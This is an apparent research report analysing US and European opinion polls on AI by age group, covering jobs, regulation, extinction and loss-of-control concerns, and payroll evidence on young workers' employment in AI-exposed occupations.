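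That consistency suggests that part of the gap comes from a general outlook, not 13 separate judgements. Young adults may be more pessimistic about AI, or about the future in general, and answer each question accordingly. Likewise, some older people who expect little harm to household bills are probably relying on their general outlook, without having studied the electricity market.

An earlier Pew survey, of 5,023 adults in June 2025, covered less tangible harms. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report that 61 percent of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42 percent of those 65 and over. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 58 and 40 percent. Older people were again more likely to be unsure, so the gaps among those with an opinion are probably smaller.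 Young adults already expected more damage to human abilities that month, although on the daily-life question they still reported less overall concern than the oldest group, by 9 points.

### Why the polls on jobs disagree

Most Americans of every age expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but pollsters disagree about which age group expects it most.

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 73 percent of adults under 30 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, about the same as those aged 30 to 49 (74 percent) and 50 to 64 (72 percent) but more than those 65 and over (63 percent). Two years earlier, 61 percent of adults under 30 had thought so. Quinnipiac found a steeper decline with age in March 2026, when 81 percent of Generation Z, 71 percent of millennials (born from 1981 to 1996) and 66 percent of baby boomers expected fewer "job opportunities for people". But in a YouGov poll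 of 2,064 adults for CBS News on May 13–15, 2026, younger people were relatively less likely than older people to foresee job losses, according to the network's *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026).

Wording may explain some of the difference between Pew and Quinnipiac. Quinnipiac's phrase "job opportunities" suggests openings, which matter most to people looking for a first job, while Pew's "fewer jobs" over 20 years covers everyone's work. Pew's long horizon may also narrow the gap between age groups, since many people who expect little change by next year could still expect large losses by 2046.

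The CBS result is harder to reconcile, and sampling may be the reason. YouGov surveys people who sign up for its panel and are paid to take part, while Pew and Annenberg recruit their panels by random sampling and Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers. Young adults who volunteer for online surveys may be unusually comfortable with technology. In another YouGov poll, for The Economist in May 2026, 33 percent of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, more than in any other age group, and 45 percent thought AI was likely to create economic gains for everyone. By contrast, young adults in the Pew and Annenberg surveys are, if anything, the least likely to expect a positive effect. Three pollsters using random samples agree that young people are at least as pessimistic about jobs as people in middle age, and that agreement deserves more weight than the two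 YouGov polls.

The age pattern changes again when people are asked about their own jobs. In spring 2026, Annenberg asked people how worried they were that AI could cause them to lose their job or have their hours reduced. Twenty-nine percent of adults under 30 were very or somewhat worried, compared with 44 percent of those aged 30 to 49 and 8 percent of those 65 and over. The figure for the oldest group is low mainly because 73 percent of them weren't working. Among people with jobs, the worried share was about 33 percent under 30, 48 percent at 30 to 49, 40 percent at 50 to 64 and 30 percent at 65 and over, though the figure for workers 65 and over is based on fewer than a hundred people.

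Quinnipiac's figures for employed people are similar, with 26 percent of Generation Z and 34 percent of millennials concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. So the young adults most pessimistic about the job market in general are not the most worried about their current jobs. They may have less to lose, since many hold temporary or entry-level jobs that they expect to leave, and their fear may be about the next job instead.

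The Economist poll may be compatible with Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's results, even though 60 percent of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried about AI, compared with about half of all adults. YouGov asked about jobs that people "and their families" depend on, so a 20-year-old could have been worried about her father's accounting job rather than her own. The poll therefore doesn't show that young workers feel most at risk themselves.

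Some of these fears come from experience. In a survey of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 3 percent said they had lost a job because of AI, and another 24 percent said they knew someone who had (Talev 2026, *Youth poll*). Employers might give different reasons for those job losses. The survey included no older group for comparison.

### Near agreement on regulation

Age groups differ much less over the pace of AI and its regulation. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 61 to 65 percent of each age group said AI was advancing too quickly. In Annenberg's summer survey, 74 percent of adults under 30 and 70 percent of those 65 and over said government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 64 and 67 percent of the two middle groups. In spring, the oldest group had been slightly more likely than the youngest to say so, at 73 percent compared with 70 percent. The gap between parties was far larger,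 with 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans answering "too little" in summer.

In Quinnipiac's results, 86 percent of those with an opinion thought the government wasn't doing enough, both in Generation Z and among people born before 1946. The shares of all respondents were 78 percent and 55 percent, a gap that arises because more than a third of the oldest generation had no opinion.

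The main exception again comes from YouGov. In its May poll for The Economist, a clear majority of adults under 30 (64 percent) said AI was developing too fast, but the share was higher among those 65 and over (79 percent). The shares for YouGov's three answers (too fast, about right and too slow) add up to 100 percent, so older people without a firm view either picked one or don't appear in the results. That might explain part of the gap, as might the makeup of YouGov's panel.

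Age groups that agree on regulating AI in general can still disagree about particular uses. In the Quinnipiac poll, Generation Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, 69 to 24 percent, while people born before 1946 supported it, 47 to 32 percent. Fifty-eight percent of Generation Z opposed the military using AI for surveillance, compared with 36 percent of baby boomers.

This is mixed evidence for the argument that younger lawmakers would be more careful with AI. If legislators shared the views of their age group, a younger Congress would want about as much regulation as the current one. It might want different rules, with tighter limits on data centres and military uses, and perhaps more attention to schools and entry-level jobs.

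### Evidence from outside the United States

In spring 2025 Pew asked its daily-life question in 25 countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *Concern and excitement about AI* that in most of these countries adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be mainly concerned. In Greece, 59 percent of the older group and 18 percent of the younger group were mainly concerned, a gap twice as large as any in Pew's American series. The gap in the United States was relatively small but statistically significant.

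Older adults in many of these countries were less likely to answer. In this case, excluding people who didn't answer would widen the gap, because the share of older adults who are concerned is already higher and would rise more.

These results don't show that young Greeks expect less harm from AI than older Greeks do. Pew used the question on which older people tend to appear most worried, and in the United States in 2025, young adults were less concerned overall but already more pessimistic about specific harms. The survey also predates the latest rise in concern among young Americans. Whether concern has since risen among young people in Greece or elsewhere is unknown.

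European surveys about work conflict with one another, as the American ones do. In spring 2026 the European Commission surveyed people in 18 member states, and fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated respondents, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026). The article gives no percentages by age, so the size of the gap is unclear. In an earlier Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, 71 percent of Europeans aged 15 to 24 judged the effect of new technologies on their job positively, compared with 61 percent of those 55 and over (Euronews, 2025). But "new technologies" covers much more than AI, and people can like the software they use at work and still fear that AI will replace them. Young Europeans may also have become more pessimistic between the two surveys, as young Americans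 did, but the questions are too different to establish that.

### What data would settle it

The most useful study would ask the same people several questions and randomly vary the wording. For example, everyone could answer both the daily-life question and the 20-year one, with a random half given a "not sure" option. That would show how much of the reversal between young and old comes from the form of the question. Pew could already do part of this, because it draws both samples from the same panel and some members probably answered both surveys.

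Surveys would also need larger samples of young people. A survey weighted like Annenberg's would need about 1,300 people in each of two age groups to measure the gap between them to within 5 points either way. That is roughly six times as many under-30s as Annenberg's has now. With smaller samples, gaps like the 8-point one on privacy will stay ambiguous.

Pollsters could ask separately about the likelihood and the severity of each harm. They could also ask the same people about the future of the country or the job market without mentioning AI. If young adults were just as gloomy about those, much of their apparent concern about AI would be a broader pessimism that AI policy would do little to relieve.

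Finally, the surveys would have to follow the same people for years. Annenberg's respondents forecast AI's impact on the country in spring 2026 and again that summer, and the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Many people changed their answers noticeably in four months, so an age gap measured in a single month may not last until the next election.

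## Whether younger people worry more about an AI catastrophe

In April 2023, Americans under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and over to say they were concerned that AI would wipe out humanity. By spring 2026, the two groups gave almost the same answer. Older people now report stronger concern than younger people about losing control of AI and about people using it to make weapons. Younger adults may still rate extinction by AI as more likely than older adults do. Very few voters treat AI as a top political issue. All of this evidence comes from the United States.

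### One question over three years

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, in April 2023, 46 percent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. More than a thousand technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in some AI development. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov revised the questionnaire to avoid steering people towards worry, and polled 1,000 adult citizens on April 7–11. Again, 46 percent were concerned, and the shares in the youngest and oldest groups differed by 30 points.

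The gap no longer appeared in March 2025, when YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,132 citizens, or a year later, when YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099. The table shows the percentage who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Poll | 18–29 | 65+ | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7–11, 2023 | 60 | 30 | 46 |
| March 5–7, 2025 | 27 | 35 | 37 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 43 | 44 | 45 |

The gap closed mainly because young adults became much less concerned. Concern among under-30s fell by 33 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, then recovered about half of that. Concern among people 65 and over rose slowly throughout. In 2026 the middle groups were close to the others, at 43 percent for ages 30 to 44 and 48 percent for ages 45 to 64. The median member of the House is in the 45 to 64 group.

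Concern among all adults also fell and then recovered. It was 43 percent in November 2023 (YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and 36 percent about a year later (MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). Much of the recovery came between March and June 2025, when concern rose from 37 to 43 percent (YouGov, 2025).

In 2023, younger people worried more than older people about an AI catastrophe, while Pew Research Center (2026) shows that older people were more uneasy about AI in daily life. Reputable polls that year could therefore support either answer about which generation "worried more about AI", depending on the question.

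### How much of this could be chance

The 2026 poll included 282 people under 30 and 209 aged 65 and over. YouGov gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, which makes the results less precise. The design effect is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. When the weights average one, it is roughly one plus the square of their standard deviation. The standard deviation here was 0.809, so the design effect is about 1.65. The 282 younger respondents therefore provide about as much information as 171 unweighted ones would.

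The variance of the difference between the two age groups is then:

1.65 × (0.43 × 0.57 / 282 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 209) ≈ 0.0034

The square root of that is about 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of error, about 11 points either way. Since the older group was one point more concerned, the true gap could be from about 12 points more concern in the older group to about 10 points more in the younger group. This range rules out a 30-point gap but not a 5-point gap in either direction.

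The same calculation for March 2025 gives a margin of about 10 points, so the 8-point gap that month, with older people more concerned, may have been due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the later rise among under-30s, from 27 to 43 percent, but it could explain the 9-point rise among people 65 and over.

The 30-point gap in April 2023 was probably real too. If the poll had about 200 people in each of the two age groups, the margin of error on the gap would have been only around 12 points. YouGov had also found a strong age effect in its much larger poll earlier that month.

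These margins are calculated as if YouGov's paid volunteers were a random sample. But YouGov used the same kind of panel each time, so bias in the panel could more easily explain an error in the overall level of concern than a change of 33 points.

### What changed in the questionnaire

YouGov kept the wording of the question almost the same but changed who it asked. In the second poll of April 2023, it first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and it didn't ask the 10 percent of respondents who answered "impossible" how concerned they were. In 2025 and 2026 it asked everyone. The screening can't have mattered much, because most people who think something is impossible would have said they weren't concerned about it. Even if the published figures left these people out, and they made up a tenth of each age group, including them would change 60 and 30 percent to 54 and 27 percent.

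The "not sure" option matters slightly more. In 2026, 22 percent of under-30s and 15 percent of people 65 and over chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, 55 percent of the younger group and 52 percent of the older group were concerned, a gap of 3 points. If every unsure younger person were concerned and no unsure older person were, the shares would be 65 and 44 percent. Even under that extreme assumption, the gap would be 21 points, smaller than in 2023.

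Much of young people's apparent fear of AI in 2023 may have been a general readiness to worry about the end of the world. In the second 2023 poll, before asking about AI, YouGov asked respondents how likely humanity was to end within periods from ten to a million years, and how concerned they were about it. Sixty-two percent of under-30s were concerned about human extinction from any cause, compared with 29 percent of those 65 and over, which is almost exactly the gap on AI. YouGov also asked about eight other possible causes. The age gap was about as large for climate change, asteroids, alien invasion, an act of God and a global inability to have children, but there was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war.

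In 2026 the question came at the end of a long series on AI. Respondents had just rated their concern about ten randomly chosen effects that AI might have, such as job losses, which 61 percent of the oldest group and 41 percent of the youngest found very concerning. People who have called several effects very concerning may be reluctant to say they aren't concerned about the worst one. This could have raised older people's reported concern more than younger people's.

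Question order probably explains only part of the change, though. YouGov's first poll in April 2023 had no questions about extinction in general, and older people were still less concerned. The order also can't explain the rise among young adults since March 2025, because the question came last in a similar series that month too. YouGov could have measured the effect by giving random halves of the sample different question orders, but it split the sample only to test the wording of a question about pausing AI.

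### Loss of control and weapons

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about several catastrophic AI risks other than extinction. The table, from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), shows the percentage who were "very concerned" about each, with job loss for comparison.

| Concern | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that humans can't control or shut down | 34 | 43 | 52 | 56 |
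| AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons | 34 | 43 | 55 | 59 |
| AI speeding up the development of more powerful AI | 29 | 40 | 48 | 53 |
| Large cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids | 42 | 44 | 59 | 61 |
| Job loss | 44 | 45 | 50 | 47 |

Older people are 19 to 25 percentage points more likely than the youngest to be very concerned about each of the four dangers that could lead to a catastrophe. The gap on job loss is only 3 points, so older people aren't simply picking the strongest answer every time.

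Younger and older people differ mostly in how strongly they worry. If we include those who are "somewhat concerned", 85 percent of the youngest and 86 percent of the oldest are concerned about losing control of AI. For biological and chemical weapons, the shares are 85 and 92 percent. Verasight offered only one other answer, "not at all concerned", and no "not sure" option, so people with a faint worry had to choose "somewhat concerned". This probably inflates the totals and may hide part of the difference between young and old.

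In YouGov's 2026 poll, 51 percent of people 65 and over were very concerned about "harmful weapons", compared with 37 percent of under-30s. Only 134 older people were asked that question, so on its own the gap is barely distinguishable from chance, but it is consistent with Verasight's result.

Oddly, older people are much more worried than the young about AI escaping control but no more worried about it ending humanity. They may think loss of control would be terrible but survivable. People can also take weapons and attacks on power grids seriously without believing anything unusual about AI, because these are familiar threats with human culprits.

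### Who thinks extinction is likely

Like most questions about concern, YouGov's doesn't separate likelihood from severity. Elsey and Moss (2023) pointed this out in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a report for the think tank Rethink Priorities, and added that some people who say they are concerned might simply mean that they feel anxious. In YouGov's 2023 results, likelihood and concern don't always match. Sixty-two percent of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. For AI, 44 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely and 46 percent were concerned.

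In 2023, younger people thought human extinction was more likely than older people did. Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 adults that April and found that the older people were, the less likely they thought AI was to cause extinction. Older adults were also much more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. That could explain their answer, since in many accounts AI has to outwit people before it can destroy humanity. YouGov asked about extinction from any cause, and 30 percent of under-30s thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, compared with 13 percent of those 65 and over. The age differences were smaller when the question covered longer periods.

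Such forecasts depend heavily on the time frame. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9 percent of adults thought human extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. YouGov's 44 percent, from the same month, came from a question with no time frame. A younger and an older person who both answer "likely" to such a question may have very different periods in mind.

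A more recent poll suggests that younger people still rate the danger higher. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Among under-30s, 21 percent chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", compared with 18 percent of those aged 30 to 44, 15 percent of those aged 45 to 64 and 11 percent of those 65 and over. The 10-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is probably real.

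But this question only measures how people rank causes against each other. Someone who thinks humanity is almost certain to survive can still name three things that might end it. AI was also far from the most common choice among the young. Sixty-one percent of them chose nuclear war and 49 percent chose climate change, compared with only 26 percent of the oldest group who chose climate change. Older people were more likely to choose a pandemic or an asteroid, which left them with fewer of their three choices for other causes.

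### Belief in the danger and support for action

In 2023, younger people thought extinction from AI more likely than older people did, but they were not the most supportive of precautions. That April, Elsey and Moss found that the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause in some AI research, although they were the least likely to believe in the danger.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked adults about a statement by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. An estimated 59 percent agreed and 26 percent disagreed. People aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with or oppose the statement, though most still supported it.

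Some young people might have disagreed with the statement because they thought other problems, such as climate change, were more urgent, not because they thought AI was safe. The ranking of small age groups is also less certain because the sample came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and the researchers used a statistical model to adjust it to the whole population. Still, the same pattern appeared in two surveys with different questions, and it is a serious problem for the view that younger decision-makers will be more careful because they take extinction more seriously.

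Support for safety rules in 2026 also rose slightly with age. In Verasight's survey, 96 percent of people 65 and over and 83 percent of under-30s supported making AI companies publish safety tests of their most powerful systems. Support was 94 and 84 percent for review by independent evaluators before release, and 84 and 80 percent for letting the federal government block a system that poses a risk. Large majorities of every age group supported these rules, though the survey did not offer a "no opinion" answer.

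### Almost nobody votes on it

People can sincerely believe something without it affecting how they vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Twenty-five percent thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

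This leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and made AI a top issue, or roughly 7 percent of those who expected it. Among everyone else, 5 or 6 percent made AI a top issue. These figures are rough because of rounding, but voters who believe AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than others to make it a top issue. Jain argues that the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly.

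Younger voters don't seem to worry more than others about an AI catastrophe. The student-run Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) covers a March 2026 survey of 3,429 registered voters, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Respondents saw pairs of issues from a list of thirty and chose the one that mattered more to their vote. They chose AI 24 percent of the time it appeared, and chose only two issues less often. AI was not among the issues that young voters chose much more often than voters overall. When asked about AI's greatest risks, voters aged 18 to 34 put less emphasis on superintelligence and cyberattacks than the whole sample did, and far more on damage to the environment.

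A test of campaign messages found a similar pattern, with a small exception among the very youngest. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for warnings about AI that would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

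Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, but they came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this result when it calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which fits Verasight's finding that older people are more concerned about weapons. The oldest group also responded strongly to messages about jobs and children.

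The method forces people to choose between messages, so it can't show whether they found a warning about extinction unconvincing or merely less moving than one about a child. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can sharply lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health. A sample of this size probably has little more than a hundred people aged 18 to 24, too few for the difference between fourth place and sixth to mean much.

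### A survey that could settle it

YouGov's question is worth keeping because there are already past results to compare with. For the next three years of results to be easier to interpret than the last three, a pollster would need to use the same wording and answer options each time. A random half of the sample should get the question before any other question about AI, and the other half after a fixed list of AI's possible harms. Comparing the two halves would show how much the list raises concern, and whether it does so more among older people.

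The same respondents should then answer separate questions on likelihood, worry and priority. They could give the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI will cause human extinction by a stated year, say how often they had worried about it in the past month, and say whether AI or another issue matters more to their vote. The pollster should publish the whole spread of the percentages, not only the average, because a few very gloomy young people could raise their group's average even if the typical young person were no gloomier than the typical old one. When Rethink Priorities asked adults for the chance of AI extinction by 2100, the average answer was 26 percent, but half answered about 15 percent or less and the most common answer was around 1 percent.

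Such a survey would have to be large. Measuring how much an age gap has changed between two polls takes about twice as many people as measuring the gap once, because both polls contain error. With weighting like YouGov's in 2026, a pollster would need about 2,500 people in each age group in each poll to measure the change to within 5 points. Reinterviewing the same people would reduce that number. YouGov reached 20,810 adults with three questions in April 2023, so the cost is not prohibitive.

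Finally, the survey should include the same questions about nuclear war and climate change. If young people's fear of AI rises and falls with their fear of the other two, they are mostly expressing a view of the future in general. If their fear of AI changes while the other two don't, they are reacting to AI.

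## Whether exposure to AI or year of birth explains the gap

Young adults expect more harm from AI than older people do, even though they use it more and frequent users are less pessimistic than non-users. Differences in use therefore probably hide part of the age gap rather than cause it. Young adults also hear more about AI and compete for more of the entry-level work it can do, and either could contribute to the gap. A weak market for first jobs explains their fears better than AI use does, though the evidence connecting the two is indirect. Year of birth explains little of the recent change in concern, because the views of people born in the same years have changed a great deal since 2021.

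### Exposure through use

In February 2026, 66 percent of American adults under 30 used chatbots such as ChatGPT, compared with 61 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 42 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 23 percent of those 65 and over, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Adults aged 30 to 49 were about as likely to use them daily (34 percent) as those under 30 (31 percent), compared with 7 percent of those 65 and over. People in their thirties and forties use AI about as much as people in their twenties, yet they are clearly less pessimistic about its effect on society.

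The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey grouped people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Fifty-four percent of non-users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 40 percent of light users and 29 percent of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. The 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Young people were the most negative age group, at 47 percent, compared with 30 percent of people 65 and over, although the results by use suggest that young people should be among the least negative.

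Both results can be true at once. The figures in this table are invented, and show how many people in each group expect harm.

| | Heavy users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 24 of 60 (40%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| Older | 2 of 20 (10%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 34 of 100 (34%) |
| Both ages | 26 of 80 (33%) | 60 of 120 (50%) | 86 of 200 (43%) |

Heavy users of AI are less negative about it than non-users in both age groups, and younger people are more negative than older people who use AI equally often. The age gap is 30 points among heavy users and among non-users, but only 18 points overall, because a larger share of younger people are heavy users.

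Annenberg's real figures allow a rough version of the same comparison. Among adults under 30, 37 percent were heavy users, 48 percent light users and 15 percent non-users. Among those 65 and over, the shares were 21, 45 and 34 percent. If views depended only on use, the percentage expecting a negative impact would be:

Under 30: 0.37 × 29 + 0.48 × 40 + 0.15 × 54 ≈ 38

65 and over: 0.21 × 29 + 0.45 × 40 + 0.34 × 54 ≈ 42

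Differences in AI use alone would make older people about 4 points more negative than younger people. Younger people were instead 17 points more negative, which leaves a difference of about 21 points unexplained.

This estimate assumes that use makes the same difference at every age. Breaking down opinion by both age and use would test that. The age gap might, for example, be large among non-users and small among heavy users, perhaps because a 22-year-old who avoids AI usually objects to it, while a 75-year-old often just hasn't tried it. Annenberg's sample is too small for this breakdown, since only about 30 respondents under 30 hadn't used AI.

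One of Pew's questions does allow a comparison of chatbot users only. Twenty percent of all adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 2 percent of those 65 and over. Among chatbot users, the share is about 30 percent for adults under 30, 23 and 17 percent for the two middle age groups, and 9 percent for those 65 and over. Young users are more critical than older users on this point, so their criticism doesn't come from unfamiliarity.

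It's also unclear whether using AI makes people less negative or whether people who dislike AI avoid it. Users and non-users don't differ much on every harm. In Annenberg's summer survey, non-users, light users and heavy users were almost equally likely to expect harm to jobs (57 to 59 percent) and to privacy (68 to 69 percent). Growth in use also doesn't reliably match changes in concern. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 11 points both among adults under 30 and among those 65 and over, but the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose 16 points in the younger group and didn't change in the older one.

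In April 2023, however, YouGov found that frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them. Among those who used the tools somewhat or very often, 63 percent were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never did. ChatGPT was less than five months old, so frequent users were early adopters, who may also have read more about AI's dangers.

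Age probably accounts for some of that gap. In 2023, frequent users were probably younger than other people, and younger people were more worried about extinction. Like the age gap in that poll, the gap also disappears for nuclear weapons, which concerned 70 percent of frequent users and 69 percent of people who never used AI. But age can't easily explain all of it. AI concerned 60 percent of people under 30 and 30 percent of people 65 and over, so age alone would produce a 26-point gap only if nearly all the frequent users were young and nearly all the people who never used AI were old.

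### Exposure through jobs

Young workers in occupations that AI could affect have fared worse since late 2022 than young workers in other occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, an American payroll company, for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then compared employment by age before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

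Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers they started with, the exposed occupations had 89, rather than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. That shortfall of 19 percent is up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample has grown.

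Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. The declines in young people's employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from experience, which would put beginners at greater risk.

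The researchers don't claim that AI caused the whole shortfall. The main difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education, because exposed occupations employ many more graduates. In a sample of firms going back to 2018, employment of young workers fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates cuts this to 9 points, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero. The lower figure is the better estimate of AI's effect if something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what they learned in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

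Interest rates are another possible cause, since they began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet, who examine whether AI is removing entry-level jobs in *Looking for the Ladder*, have raised this objection to the payroll results. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the 18-point decline, although the available measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and fits construction better than office work. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the pattern in data from online profiles and job postings, but it accounts for little of the pattern in the payroll data.

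The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem because it overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the researchers' latest update, also reports that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

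Past recessions are a further reason for caution. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public employment records to compare young and older workers. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell about 16 percent relative to what the changes among older workers and in other industries would suggest. But the same calculation gives declines of about 15 and 18 percent around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before chatbots. Exposed industries also lost older workers in those periods, whereas this time they seem to have kept them. The government's monthly household survey gives a decline of 12 percent or 2 percent for young workers, depending on whether large occupations count for more than small ones.

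Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. As EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* stresses, the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Fairlie and Wu therefore also counted people who said they wanted a job, and still found no significant rise.

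European studies mostly agree that any effect is on hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, but fewer contracts ended as well. ProMarket describes similar work by Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues, who found slower hiring of the youngest workers but little sign of fewer jobs overall. In Denmark, according to Meng and Chen, researchers found no decline in early careers that they could link to firms' adoption of AI.

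### Whether job fears follow job exposure

In the surveys, adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general but worry less about their own jobs than people aged 30 to 49. These answers make sense if employers are hiring fewer beginners while keeping the staff they have. Questions about lost jobs can miss slower hiring, because a graduate whom nobody hires hasn't lost a job. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement.

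Other fears match measured exposure less well. People aged 30 to 49 worry most about their own jobs, but employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent among workers aged 35 to 49. They may worry more because they have mortgages to pay and children to support. Measured exposure is higher in occupations that employ many graduates, but in the European Commission's 2026 survey, fear of losing jobs to AI was greater among less educated people.

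The payroll data and the surveys also use different age groups. The large shortfall in the payroll data applies to workers aged 22 to 25. At ages 26 to 30, the decline in the most exposed occupations is about 5 points and could be due to chance. Surveys put everyone aged 18 to 29 in one group, so a 19-year-old student and an employed 28-year-old nurse count equally towards its pessimism, though neither is in the group whose employment fell.

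Researchers could test this directly by asking people their occupation and their opinion of AI, then comparing people of the same age whose work is more or less exposed to AI. If 24-year-old junior programmers were no more pessimistic about jobs than 24-year-old electricians, the fear would more likely come from news and conversation than from personal risk.

### Exposure through hearing about AI

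Awareness of AI falls with age. Gottfried and colleagues report that 66 percent of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 52 percent of those aged 30 to 49, 35 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 20 percent of those 65 and over. Almost a third of the oldest group had heard nothing about chatbots or didn't answer. In summer, Annenberg asked about AI in general and found that 34 percent of adults under 30 had heard "a great deal", compared with 11 percent of those 65 and over.

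The age group that hears most about AI is thus also the most pessimistic, but people who hear more aren't more pessimistic in general. Forty-one percent of heavy users had heard a great deal about AI, compared with 14 percent of non-users, yet heavy users were much less negative. What people hear may matter more than how much they hear. A student whose friends complain about job applications and a retired doctor who reads about new drugs could both say they had heard a great deal. Awareness probably does affect whether people have an opinion at all. Someone who has barely heard of chatbots has little basis for a forecast, which may be one reason so many older people answer "not sure".

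### Age, cohort and period effects

Exposure aside, young people might be more pessimistic because of their stage of life (an age effect) or because of when they were born (a cohort effect). Opinion might also have shifted at every age (a period effect). If looking for a first job makes people fear AI, for example, today's 22-year-olds should become less afraid as they get older, while the next group of 22-year-olds should become afraid. If encountering AI as students makes people distrust it, that distrust might last for the rest of their lives.

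One survey can't separate age from cohort, because everyone who is 24 in 2026 was born in 2001 or 2002. It can't reveal a period effect either, since it has no earlier or later year for comparison. Repeated surveys help less than one might expect, because the three quantities remain tied together:

age = survey year − birth year

Suppose the share of people worried about AI rises by one percentage point with each year of age, and nothing else affects it. The results would be the same if age had no effect, but worry rose by one point a year among everyone and was one point lower for each later year of birth. Researchers couldn't distinguish these explanations by running more surveys. They have to add an assumption, such as a limit on how fast growing older can change people's opinions.

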